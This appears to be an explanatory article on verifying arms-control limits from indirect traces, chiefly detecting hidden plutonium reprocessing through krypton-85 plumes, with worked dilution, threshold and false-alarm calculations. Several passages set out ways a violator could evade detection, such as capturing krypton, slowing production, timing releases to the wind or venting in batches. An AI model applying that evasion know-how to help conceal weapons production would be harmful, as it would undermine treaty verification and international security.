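# Detecting covert production from indirect traces to verify arms-control limits

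## What it means to verify a limit from traces

In arms-control verification, one party to a treaty judges whether another is keeping it. Many treaties ban or cap the production of materials such as plutonium for weapons, nerve agents, or industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer. Each state usually declares the plants it runs and the amounts it makes, and a verifier checks the declaration. The verifier may be an international inspectorate, a rival government or, for some gases, a loose network of atmospheric scientists. Counting and weighing what a state has declared is laborious but fairly well understood. Finding what it left out is a different task, because an inspector cannot ask to see a building that nobody suspects. It is possible because production leaves traces that others can sample or photograph from a distance, such as gas escaping from a stack, dust settling on a window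 sill, or a river running slightly warm.

Iraq's covert nuclear programme led inspectors to look for such traces. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement in force since 1970 under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body in Vienna that checks this promise through inspections known as safeguards, regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared. Iraq ran prototype equipment for making bomb material alongside those civilian facilities. The US Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a background paper for Congress, that inspectors typically had no access to unlisted buildings, even ones next door to those they visited. The programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors with a right to enter suspected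 sites collected dust, soil and plants and sent them to laboratories. IAEA staff told the office that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed the work. The office added that if Iraq had expected sampling, it might have built elsewhere, at greater cost and with more risk of discovery by other means.

### The missing list

The IAEA now separates the correctness of a declaration (whether the listed amounts are right) from its completeness (whether anything is missing). An *undeclared facility* is a site that a state did not report even though a treaty required it to, such as a second enrichment hall behind a declared one.

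To check that a declaration is correct, inspectors need a list of declared items from which to calculate how many to sample. Suppose a store holds N = 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and inspectors want to know whether the state has removed 8 kg. A state that empties whole cans must empty D = 4 of them. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, IAEA (2022) gives the number of cans to check as n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the chance of missing the removal and measurement error is negligible. Inspectors must check 32 cans for an even chance of catching the removal and 106 for a 95 per cent chance. An undeclared plant has no N, and checking more of the declared cans would not help to find it. The US National Academies made the same distinction in *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), which found that inspectors have the procedures and technology to verify declared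 stockpiles at declared sites with high confidence, but that hidden stocks and hidden production could still exist.

The 8 kg in the example is the *significant quantity* of plutonium, the approximate amount at which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb, after allowing for manufacturing losses. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) that sustains a chain reaction. The agency also estimates that a state needs 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, and one to three months if the plutonium is still inside used reactor fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has likewise deemed a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond to them.

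Proposals for treaties on artificial intelligence need their own units, and the usual candidates are the *H100-equivalent* and the *FLOP*. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and is used to count the computation spent on training a model. No treaty yet sets an amount in either unit comparable to the 8 kg.

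### From release to conclusion

Every detection method follows the same steps. Production releases something, the release travels, someone measures it, an analyst compares the measurement with what is normal and with known samples, and someone draws a conclusion. The example here is a hidden reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium.

A reprocessing plant cannot keep everything in. Fluids under pressure seep past pumps and valve seals, and moving solids creates particles fine enough to pass the best filters. A *signature* is a measurable trace that helps distinguish the activity that left it from other activities. Iodine-129, a radioactive product of splitting atoms, is a signature of reprocessing. The *source term* is how much of the trace gets out, and how fast, for a given amount of production. The Office of Technology Assessment used 1991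 emissions from Britain's Sellafield plant to estimate releases from a small plant that makes 8 kg of plutonium a year and controls its emissions. If it processed old fuel, the small plant would probably still release 125 g of iodine-129 a year into water, along with 15 g of technetium-99 and only 12 mg of carbon-14. The source terms of two traces from one plant can differ by a factor of ten thousand, so the choice of trace matters even before anyone builds an instrument.

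Wind or water then carries the release away and dilutes it. Releases into rivers are easier to trace, because sediment keeps a record and a team can follow a positive sample upstream. After the war, the IAEA sampled 50 river stations in Iraq every two years. Releases into air are harder to trace, because a plume shifts with the wind and catching a short one takes many stations and frequent checks. *Inverse modelling* partly makes up for this by using measured concentrations and weather data to calculate where emissions came from and how strong they were. For example, if a station records a rise only when the wind blows from one of two valleys, the source probably lies in that valley. The same atmospheric models also run forwards, and Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) point out in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* that a team with a suspect location can use them to choose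 where to sample.

Before the laboratory returns a result, the verifier needs to set a *detection threshold*, the measured level above which it treats a result as a signal. Suppose a station takes one air sample a day and innocent results follow a bell curve. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3 per cent of innocent samples exceed it, or eight a year. At three standard deviations, one innocent sample exceeds it every two years. The share of innocent measurements above the threshold is the *false alarm rate*. The *detection probability* is the chance that a real violation of a given size produces a result above the threshold, for instance the chance that at least one sample exceeds it during a year of hidden reprocessing. Raising the threshold lowers both, so fewer false alarms means more missed violations unless the measurements improve.

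Even where there is no covert production, measurements of a trace are seldom zero, because of *background*, the level and variation of the same trace from all other sources. Inspectors in Iraq examined one building whose concrete contained 25 parts per million of uranium, close to the grade of mineable ore, so uranium in the dust there did not by itself prove covert production. Analysts therefore also need a *reference sample*, material or data of known origin to compare with unknown ones. In a study of North Korea that Glaser and Niemeyer describe, researchers used satellite images of the waste piles at Pyongsan, the country's only known uranium mine, as the reference and had an algorithm search for similar piles elsewhere.

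The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a match supports a finding of violation. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a violation occurred than if it did not. If a plant violating the limit would leave a certain kind of dust in 60 cases out of 100 and a compliant plant in 2, the ratio is 30. Natural uranium turns up nearly everywhere, so finding it has a ratio close to 1 and is very weak evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that samples would usually not produce a "smoking gun" and that inspectors would have to combine them with other information.

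### What makes a trace useful

A reactor or factory releases dozens of substances, and most are useless to a verifier. The same office listed six tests for radioactive isotopes, including that the process makes a reasonable quantity of the isotope and that the isotope does not occur naturally, does not decay too fast, and travels and collects well. More broadly, a good trace of any kind is hard to avoid releasing, specific to the activity, mobile, long-lived enough to reach the instrument, and measurable in tiny amounts.

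| Trace | Hard to avoid releasing | Specific | Mobile | Long-lived | Measurable in tiny amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krypton-85 (gas from reprocessing) | Yes, hard to trap | Partly: legal plants emit it too | Very | Half-life 10.8 years | Yes |
| Uranium particles | Yes, though filters cut them sharply | Very, if enriched | Little | Yes | Yes, single particles |
| Nerve-agent breakdown products | Partly: a careful plant contains its waste | Some are, others have civilian sources | Little | Some last for years | Yes, if chemists know what to seek |
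| CFC-11 (banned foam and refrigerant gas) | Yes | Partly: old foam still leaks it | Very | About 50 years in the air | Yes |
| Heat of a computing site | Yes, nearly all its power becomes heat | No | No | No, it fades when machines stop | No, it has to stand out from its surroundings |

An isotope's half-life is the property a violator can most easily exploit. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so a state that stores its fuel for 100 days before dissolving it cuts the iodine-131 to less than a five-thousandth of its original amount. Krypton-85 falls by less than 2 per cent over the same period. The office left out isotopes with half-lives above 100 million years because they occur in nature, so detecting them does not point to a particular source.

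Mobility involves a similar tradeoff. Krypton-85 and CFC-11 mix into the whole atmosphere and stay there for years, so a distant station can measure them, but every new release arrives on top of decades of old ones. Uranium particles mostly settle in or near the building, where they leave specific and lasting evidence that somebody has to go and collect. *Wide-area monitoring to detect undeclared nuclear facilities*, a Pacific Northwest Laboratory paper from the mid-1990s, gives the requirements for long-range monitoring: the signature must move, and the analyst must be able to separate it from background and attribute it to a source.

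Whether a laboratory can measure a trace depends partly on what the chemist already suspects. In *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, a set of slides from the chemical weapons inspectorate, Jonathan Forman and Hugh Gregg (2014) explain that soil or residue usually holds more than one part per million of the substance, enough for a general survey of the compounds present. In blood or urine, the intact agent has probably gone, and its by-products are below five parts per billion. A general survey fails at that level, so the laboratory must look for specific compounds chosen in advance.

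Heat is the weakest trace in the table, but it has some use. A small reactor that makes 8 kg of plutonium a year gives off about 30 megawatts of heat. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that infrared instruments on aircraft or satellites could detect this even where the temperature rose only a few degrees. It also noted that a state could put the reactor in an industrial area or beside a power station, where its heat would be less conspicuous. A computing site that draws 30 megawatts releases about as much heat and can be hidden in the same places, but it emits no isotopes that would distinguish it from its neighbours.

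### What three treaties permit

A trace that never leaves a site is of little use to a verifier who isn't allowed to enter, so the rights a treaty grants largely determine which traces are useful.

Nuclear safeguards go furthest. After Iraq's covert nuclear programme came to light, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states may add to their basic safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must disclose all parts of its nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, as well as its research and its manufacture and export of nuclear equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, inspectors may ask to visit any location they specify on at least 24 hours' notice, or at least two hours' notice for certain inspections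 of declared plants. They may take environmental samples at the locations they specify.

The protocol also provides for wide-area sampling of air, water and soil across a region, to look for plants that nobody yet suspects. The IAEA's Board of Governors would have to approve the method first, and Glaser and Niemeyer reported in 2021 that the agency was not using it, although it is the legal tool that best fits the problem of the missing list. Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 137 had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of these, the agency concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use; for 61, it could conclude this only for declared material. In 2026 the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, still counted 75 states in the first group, with 63 evaluations open.

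The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors broader sampling rights when the suspicion is more serious. In routine visits to chemical plants, as Forman and Gregg describe them, the plant's own staff take the samples, which are used to check that no undeclared chemicals from the treaty's control lists are present. If another state demands a challenge inspection, the inspectors do the sampling and may take wipes, air, soil and effluent around the perimeter. When they investigate an alleged attack, they may collect any samples they consider necessary, in any quantity, including munition fragments and blood. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although in principle it is a strong response to a hidden plant.

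The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out ozone-destroying chemicals such as CFC-11, has no inspectorate. Governments report their production, imports and exports each year, and a committee takes up cases where a state misses its targets. *Verifying Compliance Constructs to Constrain Counterspace Capabilities* (Secure World Foundation, 2024), a survey of disarmament and environmental agreements, lists national reporting as one of five core verification practices, alongside inspections by other parties or by an organisation. The protocol relies almost entirely on reporting. The independent check comes from scientists who measure the atmosphere but have no right to enter factories. This check works only because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere and stays there for a long time, so a treaty of the same design would not work for uranium dust.

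### Watching from outside and going in

Another of the five practices, the use of *national technical means*, does not require an invitation from the observed state. These means are the satellites and other instruments with which one state observes another from outside its territory or from space. Michael Krepon, of the Stimson Center in Washington, traces their legal protection to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and its companion, the SALT I agreement on missile numbers. The parties agreed not to interfere with each other's means of verification or use deliberate concealment against them, but they never defined the term. According to a study from the Stockholm institute SIPRI, the United States preferred to leave it undefined because some of its methods were too sensitive to discuss and an incomplete list would have cast doubt on whether the omitted methods were protected.

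The Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* defines monitoring as the technical ability to observe activity. Observing traces is monitoring, while verification also requires showing whether a party complies. From outside a site, an analyst can see construction, traffic, cooling and sometimes a plume. Optical satellites are of little use at night or under cloud, and weapons stores generally emit nothing to detect. Detection also depends on the kind of plant. An extensive study for the IAEA, which Glaser and Niemeyer summarise, found that wide-area sampling would detect undeclared reprocessing more easily than most other activities and would have the greatest difficulty with gas-centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium in fast-spinning cylinders. A state that knows this can choose centrifuges to make detection harder.

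Inspectors on site can wipe a surface to learn what passed through a room years earlier, question staff and compare records, but they need consent and cost money. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took a more limited approach, allowing up to 30 resident inspectors at the gates of one missile factory each in the United States and the Soviet Union. Those inspections cost about half as much as the IAEA's entire budget at the time, which covered more than 900 facilities in almost 60 countries. The method also works only if inspectors already know where the factory is.

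Assessments differ on how well outside sensing can find undeclared sites. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that technologies then under development could significantly raise the chances of locating them, though it called wide-area air monitoring very expensive. R. Scott Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had deployed a robust system. He blamed cost, the limits of detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the signals themselves, and he expected countermeasures to push long-term verification of nuclear agreements onto other methods. The disagreement is largely about the state being monitored, since better instruments help against one that is careless or unaware of them, while Kemp doubts their value against one that designs its plant to evade them.

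Inspectors often ask to enter a site because of something observed from outside, and they collect samples once they are in. If the state refuses, satellites can still photograph the site, but inspectors cannot collect dust from inside it. In November 2026, Iran had still not let IAEA inspectors into an enrichment plant or shown them its design plans, according to a confidential agency report seen by Reuters and covered in CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

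## Detecting a gas plume: dilution, thresholds and false alarms

Wind carries gas past a site's fence, so a verifier can sample the air even when a state refuses entry. The best-studied case is krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms in reactor fuel as uranium atoms split. It stays inside the fuel rods until workers cut them up and dissolve them to extract the plutonium, then leaves through the stack. Krypton reacts with almost nothing, so it passes through the filters that catch iodine and dust, and rain does not wash it out of the air.

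### How much krypton comes with a bomb's worth of plutonium

The source term depends mainly on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Krypton keeps building up while some of the new plutonium is itself split, so older fuel holds more krypton per kilogram of plutonium. A small plant at Karlsruhe in Germany, which reprocessed civilian fuel from 1971 to 1990, released on average 28 terabecquerels (TBq) per kilogram of plutonium. One TBq is a million million radioactive decays per second. A weapons programme removes its fuel early to keep the plutonium nearly pure plutonium-239, so it releases about half as much krypton, 14 TBq per kilogram. Producing one significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, therefore releases about 112 TBq.

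*Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018), a report for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, gives nearly the same figure. A year after leaving the reactor, lightly used fuel with 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium contains 7.5 g of krypton-85, or 110 TBq. In routine operation, a reprocessing plant releases all of the krypton, 8 per cent of the iodine-129 and about one part in ten million of the plutonium. Measured in becquerels, the krypton release is some 85 times that of tritium, the next largest. Air samplers can detect the tritium only within about 10 km, and only from plants separating more than 15 significant quantities of plutonium a year.

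Storing the fuel for a few months barely reduces the krypton, so a violator would do better to capture it. Cryogenic distillation, which chills the exhaust until its gases separate by boiling point, can hold back 99 to 99.9 per cent of the krypton. Plants in the United States and Japan have tried it experimentally, but none is believed to run it routinely. Ozone builds up in the equipment and can explode, and a leak from storage would release weeks' worth of krypton at once. Schoeppner concludes that a secret plant could install such a system, though it would be a prototype, prone to accidents and likely to slow production. The calculations below assume that all the krypton escapes, so they do not apply to a state that captures it.

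The rate of release matters as much as the total. Schoeppner describes a design study for a "quick and simple" plant inside a converted dairy, winery or oil works. Builders might finish it in four to six months, and from above it would look like any other factory. It could process one power-reactor fuel assembly a day and separate 8 kg of plutonium in about a week. Releasing 112 TBq evenly over a week gives a rate of 1.9 × 10⁸ Bq per second. A plant that took a year to separate the same 8 kg would release about 3.6 × 10⁶ Bq per second, 52 times less.

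### From the stack to the sampler

The usual estimate of the concentration downwind is the Gaussian plume formula, which treats the gas as spreading in one bell curve sideways and another vertically:

C = Q / (2π u σy σz) × exp(−y²/2σy²) × [exp(−(z − H)²/2σz²) + exp(−(z + H)²/2σz²)]

C is the concentration in Bq per cubic metre, Q the release rate in Bq per second and u the wind speed in metres per second. The sampler stands y metres to the side of the plume's centre line and z metres above the ground, and the gas comes out at height H. The standard deviations σy and σz give the plume's width and depth in metres. Both grow with distance downwind, faster in turbulent air than in still air.

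The first fraction divides the amount of gas released each second by the volume of air that the wind carries past in that second. The exponential in y lowers the concentration for a sampler off the centre line. The bracket has two terms because the ground reflects gas back up, as if a mirror-image stack stood below the surface.

For a sampler on the ground, on the centre line and downwind of a low vent, the dilution factor in seconds per cubic metre simplifies to C/Q = 1/(π u σy σz). With standard values of σy and σz for open country, the plant in the worked example would produce about 50 Bq per cubic metre at 5 km on a sunny afternoon with a 3 m/s wind, about 350 under an overcast sky with a 5 m/s wind, and about 5,600 on a clear, nearly still night. A 60-metre stack would reduce the night concentration to about a sixth, because much of the plume would pass overhead. Schoeppner's *Detecting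 Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East* gives the normal level in the northern hemisphere as 1.36 Bq per cubic metre in 2010. The plume at 5 km would therefore be unmistakable in any of these conditions, provided it passes over the sampler.

*A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing* (Kemp and Schlosser, 2008) recommends a threshold of 0.14 Bq per cubic metre above background for readings taken at Tsukuba, Japan. At a release rate of 1.9 × 10⁸ Bq per second, a sampler could detect the plume out to the distance where the dilution factor falls to about 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds per cubic metre.

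Over such distances the plume stops growing upwards, because gas released near the ground mixes through the lowest layer of the atmosphere within a day or two. This layer has a depth h of a few hundred metres to 2 km, and the dilution factor on the centre line becomes 1/(√(2π) σy u h). By a common rule of thumb, σy grows by half a metre for every second of travel. The wind speed then cancels out, because a faster wind stretches the plume more but leaves it less time to widen. The concentration at the plume's centre falls to the threshold at roughly 1,000 km if the layer is 1,000 m deep and at roughly 500 km if it is 2,000 m deep.

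Simulations support distances of this order. Roß (2010), in *Simulation of atmospheric krypton-85 transport*, modelled six-hour releases from hypothetical sites and assumed that inspectors could take samples close to the plume's centre. His smallest release, 3.2 TBq, averaged 1.5 × 10⁸ Bq per second, close to the rate for the plant in the worked example. It was detectable in most cases up to 24 hours after the release stopped, by which time a 5 m/s wind would have carried it about 430 km. The chance of detection fell considerably over the following days.

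A fixed station does worse because it cannot follow the plume. If the wind blows equally often in every direction during a week, the gas spreads round a full circle, and a station at distance x records a weekly average of Q/(2π x u h). In an ordinary week, with a 5 m/s wind and a layer 1,000 m deep, that average falls to the threshold at 42 km. In a calm week (2 m/s and 500 m) the distance is 210 km, and in a windy one (10 m/s and 2,000 m) it is about 10 km. Real winds favour some directions, so a well-placed station can detect the gas from further away.

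These weekly distances shrink in proportion to the release. In an ordinary week, the plume from a plant that took a year to produce its 8 kg would fall below the threshold within a kilometre, as would the plume from a plant that captured 99 per cent of its krypton.

### What the stations around Karlsruhe recorded

Measurements around the Karlsruhe plant provide a check on this arithmetic. Stations at five distances collected weekly air samples between 1985 and 1988, and researchers used them to calculate how often the separation of 4 kg of plutonium in a week would have been detected. Karlsruhe's fuel held twice as much krypton per kilogram of plutonium as weapons fuel, so separating 4 kg there released 112 TBq, the same as separating 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium.

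| Distance from the plant | Detection probability per weekly sample, 4 kg a week | Smallest detectable rate, weapons-grade plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 80–90% | 2 g a week |
| 5 km | 70% | 40 g a week |
| 39 km | 40% | 200 g a week |
| 130 km | 15% | 1,000 g a week |

The crude estimate of 42 km for an ordinary week is consistent with a detection probability of 40 per cent at 39 km. More surprisingly, a station 5 km from the plant missed the plume in three weeks out of ten, although the plume there is hundreds of times stronger than detection requires. Presumably the wind seldom blew towards the station in those weeks. A second station on another side of the plant would recover more of them than a better detector, which would recover few.

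The last column gives the smallest production rates that the stations could have detected at all, not the rates they could detect reliably. If a station at 130 km misses 8 kg a week in 85 weeks out of 100, it will nearly always miss 1 kg. Schoeppner nevertheless presents these rates as reliably detectable and compares them with a figure from Japan, 6,300 g a week at 60 km. The Japanese station seems to need six times as much production as a German one twice as far away, which he takes as a sign of how much local winds matter.

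The two figures measure different things. The 6,300 g a week is equivalent to the 900 g a day that Kemp and Schlosser expected to detect with a probability of 80 per cent. The smallest rate they detected was 45 g a day, about 315 g a week, which falls between the German results for 39 km and 130 km. Tsukuba had the higher detection probability, 80 per cent for 6.3 kg a week at 60 km, against 40 per cent for 8 kg at 39 km in the German results. Winds probably explain much of that gap, since Kemp and Schlosser found that weather was the main influence on detection, but the winds favoured the Japanese station.

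Fewer than 3.5 per cent of the Karlsruhe samples taken at distances up to 40 km were false alarms. At a rate of 3.5 per cent, a station sampling weekly would produce nearly two false alarms a year.

### Where to put the threshold

Tsukuba is sometimes downwind of the Tokai reprocessing plant. Kemp and Schlosser used krypton readings from the city to work out how small an excess a verifier should act on. They recommended a threshold of at least 3.4 standard deviations (the 0.14 Bq per cubic metre used above), with a theoretical false alarm rate of 0.05 per cent.

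One standard deviation is thus about 0.041 Bq per cubic metre, or 3 per cent of the 2010 background. *Modelling 85Kr datasets with python for applications in tracer hydrology* gives the same 3 per cent as the measurement error of the standard laboratory method. The threshold is therefore a reading about 10 per cent above normal, taken with a method that is typically off by 3 per cent. If the background held steady, a laboratory that halved its error could halve the threshold, which would double the distance of 42 km in an ordinary week.

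The 0.05 per cent false-alarm rate does not quite match a normal distribution, in which 0.034 per cent of readings fall more than 3.4 standard deviations above the average. Counting equally low readings as well doubles the share to 0.067 per cent. Estimating the standard deviation from about 90 samples would produce 0.05 per cent, because a small sample makes extreme readings slightly more likely, but Kemp and Schlosser may have had another reason. The difference matters little in practice, since fifty stations sampling weekly produce 2,600 results a year, which means 1.3 expected false alarms at 0.05 per cent and 0.9 at 0.034 per cent.

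It matters far more that both figures assume random error around a steady background, because real background has peaks, mostly from the plumes of legal plants. At the 3.5 per cent false-alarm rate that bounds the Karlsruhe results, the same 50 stations would raise about 90 false alarms a year.

The table shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed plumes, calculated by applying the bell curve to the 50 stations and to a plume that adds exactly 0.14 Bq per cubic metre to a week's average.

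| Threshold, in standard deviations | Excess over background, Bq/m³ | False alarm rate | False alarms a year, 50 stations | Chance of detecting the plume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 2.3% | 59 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.13% | 3.5 | 66% |
| 3.4 | 0.14 | 0.034% | 0.9 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.003% | 0.1 | 27% |

A plume exactly as strong as the threshold has an even chance of being detected, since measurement error lowers the reading as often as it raises it. With the threshold set at 3.4 standard deviations, a plume must add about 0.21 Bq per cubic metre to have a 95 per cent chance of detection. The distances worked out earlier therefore give an even chance of detection, and a station would have to be about a third closer to have a 95 per cent chance.

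Which threshold in the table is right depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only leads a technician to take another sample, 59 false alarms a year are tolerable, but a government that accused a neighbour 59 times a year would soon lose credibility. In his simulations for the Middle East, Schoeppner considers collecting 50 to 100 air samples a day at random places and counts a reading as elevated at two standard deviations. If innocent readings followed a bell curve, that scheme would produce about one to two false alarms a day, or more than 400 a year. It could work only with a cheap second check.

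The second check can be another sample. If the verifier raises an alarm only when two independent samples in a row exceed two standard deviations, the false alarm rate falls to 2.3 per cent of 2.3 per cent, or about 0.05 per cent. Kemp and Schlosser gave the same rate for their much higher threshold. If the plume adds 0.14 Bq per cubic metre to both samples, the detection probability is 84 per cent instead of 50. The gain disappears if the wind shifts before the second sample, which is likely when each one takes a week. A legal plant's plume could still cause a false alarm, because it would raise both readings.

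### Repeated samples

If one sample detects the plume with probability p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 130 km from Karlsruhe, where p is 15 per cent, ten weekly samples give an 80 per cent chance of detection. Reaching 95 per cent takes 19 samples at that distance and six at 39 km.

A plant that separates 8 kg a week has enough for ten bombs after ten weeks, so a distant station with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by then gives a late warning. A slower plant gives the verifier more samples before the first bomb, but each sample is less likely to detect it. The table uses Kemp and Schlosser's results to show which effect is larger. It assumes their percentages apply to weekly samples and counts only the samples completed before the plant has separated its first 8 kg.

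| Weapons-grade plutonium separated | Days to reach 8 kg | Chance per sample | Completed samples | Chance of detection before 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 g a day | 9 | 80% | 1 | 80% |
| 300 g a day | 27 | 50% | 3 | 88% |
| 100 g a day | 80 | 10% | 11 | 69% |
| 45 g a day | 178 | 0.6% | 25 | 14% |

Slowing production from 900 to 300 g a day does not help a violator, but slowing it below 100 g a day helps a great deal, because the plume then rarely exceeds the threshold and extra weeks of sampling add almost nothing to the chance of detection. Evading detection this way takes half a year for one bomb, which may be acceptable to a state with no deadline.

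These calculations assume that the samples are independent, but weather often makes them correlated. A station might lie downwind of a plant for half the year, with a 30 per cent chance of detection each week, and upwind for the other half, with no chance. Its average is 15 per cent, the same as at 130 km from Karlsruhe. Over ten consecutive weeks, the chance of detection is 97 per cent in the downwind season and zero in the upwind season. A plant that starts at a random time therefore faces about a 49 per cent chance of detection, instead of the 80 per cent that independent samples would give. A violator who knew the wind pattern would operate in the upwind season.

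Placing several stations in different directions removes much of this problem, because a wind that carries the plume away from one will often carry it to another. Schoeppner simulated a plume from Israel's reprocessing plant at Dimona for every day of 2010, assuming that the plant separates 18 kg of plutonium a year and releases its krypton steadily. A detector in south-western Jordan would have detected the plume on about 10 per cent of days. If those days were scattered at random, a month of daily samples would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting it at least once. Two or three stations in the most common wind directions would give nearly constant coverage, and he thinks it very unlikely that a plant could time its releases to avoid them all.

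Detection is harder at Yongbyon, North Korea's reprocessing site, because hills and winds keep the plume close to the plant. Schoeppner estimates that during a campaign producing about 135 g of plutonium a day, a detector in Pyongyang, 100 km away, would detect the krypton on about 15 per cent of days. Detection outside the country is unlikely unless the plant separates about 8 kg of plutonium a week. In the mid- to late 1990s, Russian intelligence brought CIA-supplied detection equipment, which probably measured krypton-85, into the Russian embassy in Pyongyang.

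Both examples concern a plant whose location is known. In such cases, the method is particularly well suited to confirming that a closed plant has stayed closed, and Schoeppner recommends it for this purpose, since any clear excess from the plant's direction would be evidence that it had restarted. Detecting no excess is weaker evidence that the plant is closed, because a station upwind of a busy plant also records nothing. Schoeppner rules out using the method to check whether a plant produces more plutonium than declared, because the concentration at a station depends so heavily on wind and the timing of releases that nobody can use it to estimate production with much accuracy.

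Releasing gas in batches changes the chance of detection. If the worked plant vents its week's krypton in a single day, the release rate that day is seven times higher, and so is the plant's contribution to a daily sample taken downwind. A weekly sample shows no such gain because it averages that day with six days without a release. If the wind blows away from the station on the day of the release, the station misses the entire week's production.

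### Faster instruments

Krypton sampling began in aircraft. In the 1950s, British Canberra bombers flew over the Soviet Union, usually above 6 km, with a compressor in the bomb bay that filled pressure bottles with air. Laboratories in Britain then measured the krypton. Ground stations still need a lot of air and time.

*Krypton-85 datasets of the northern and southern hemisphere* describes how the German radiation protection office and its partners measure krypton-85 in air. A pump draws about a litre of air a minute for a week through a column of charcoal cooled with liquid nitrogen, which traps the krypton. A pressure of half an atmosphere keeps the oxygen and nitrogen from condensing. Staff then heat the column to 300°C, flush the gas into a one-litre aluminium container and ship it to a laboratory in Freiburg. There, chemists remove carbon dioxide, the remaining light gases and xenon,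 and put the krypton into a counter that registers each radioactive decay. Ten cubic metres of air yield 2 to 5 ml of krypton.

The method needs so much air because few krypton-85 atoms decay during a measurement. A litre of ordinary northern air holds roughly 670,000 of them, but only about seven decay in an hour and a half. A precision of 3 per cent requires about 1,100 counts, so a perfect decay counter would need more than nine days to record them from that litre.

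Atom-trap analysis counts the atoms themselves. *Rapid Processing of 85Kr/Kr Ratios using Atom Trap Trace Analysis* (Zappala, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) describes an instrument at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Krypton enters a vacuum chamber, where an electrical discharge puts some of the atoms into a long-lived excited state. Lasers tuned to one isotope slow its atoms, and laser light and magnetic fields hold them in place. Other isotopes absorb light at slightly different wavelengths, so they are not trapped. The operators compare how fast krypton-85 and stable krypton-83 load into the trap, then run a reference gas on the same day to correct for drift in the instrument.

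The main weakness is that the discharge drives krypton into the chamber walls, and some of it leaks out into the next sample. Under the older procedure, the team had to spend 16 hours out of every 24 washing the chamber with argon. Zappala and colleagues shortened the washes, dropped the liquid-nitrogen cooling and corrected for the leftover gas with a simple model, which raised the instrument's output from one sample a day to six. Their results for six calibration gases, from almost no krypton-85 to nearly four times the normal level in air, agreed with decay counting at the University of Bern. The error is 3 to 5 per cent, and the correction adds less than 0.8 per cent.

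They built the method to date groundwater, but the correction would also matter to a verifier. On their figures, a sample with nearly four times the normal krypton-85 would make the next sample read about 4 per cent too high if its true level were normal. That error is only a third of the way to the Tsukuba threshold, but it is more than one standard deviation.

Other groups have since cut the time and the amount of air further. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) reached a precision of 3 per cent with one litre of air in an hour and a half. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Online monitoring of atmospheric krypton-85 with hourly time resolution*, connected an atom trap to an automatic purifier that draws in outside air. The system uses 3 litres per measurement and gives a result every hour and a half. In a trial run, it made 20 measurements in 31 hours. *Automated Sampling and Extraction of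 Krypton from Small Air Samples* (2014), a poster at an IAEA safeguards symposium, proposed that inspectors collect a litre or so of air on site and either send it to a laboratory or store it until there was a reason to analyse it, so they would not need a trap in the field.

These instruments help because a short sample does not average the plume away, although they are no more precise than the decay counter and so do not lower the threshold. If a plume crosses a station for six hours and adds 1 Bq per cubic metre, the excess averaged over a week is 0.036 Bq per cubic metre, a quarter of the threshold, and the weekly sample misses it. A reading taken while the plume is overhead is seven times the threshold, and a second reading soon afterwards can confirm it. Knowing the hour of arrival also lets an analyst work out which way the wind was blowing, which makes inverse modelling much more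 precise.

More readings also mean more chances for a false alarm. A station that measures every hour and a half takes about 5,800 readings a year, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, 50 such stations would raise around 146 false alarms a year. If the errors follow a bell curve, bringing the total back to 1.3 would require a threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations, or 0.18 Bq per cubic metre. The higher threshold would miss some weak plumes, but not ones like the six-hour plume above.

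Routine monitoring does not yet match what laboratories can do. *20 years of Krypton-85 measurements revisited*, by Brander, Ross and colleagues, explains that the German network has sampled the air since 1973 and still does so weekly. They are now testing whether weekly samples can reveal a new plant at all. Their trial case is the closure of the two reprocessing plants at Sellafield in Britain, in 2018 and 2022. If the data clearly show one large source disappearing while the French plant at La Hague keeps running nearby, they might also show an unknown one starting up.

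## Other sources that hide or imitate the signal

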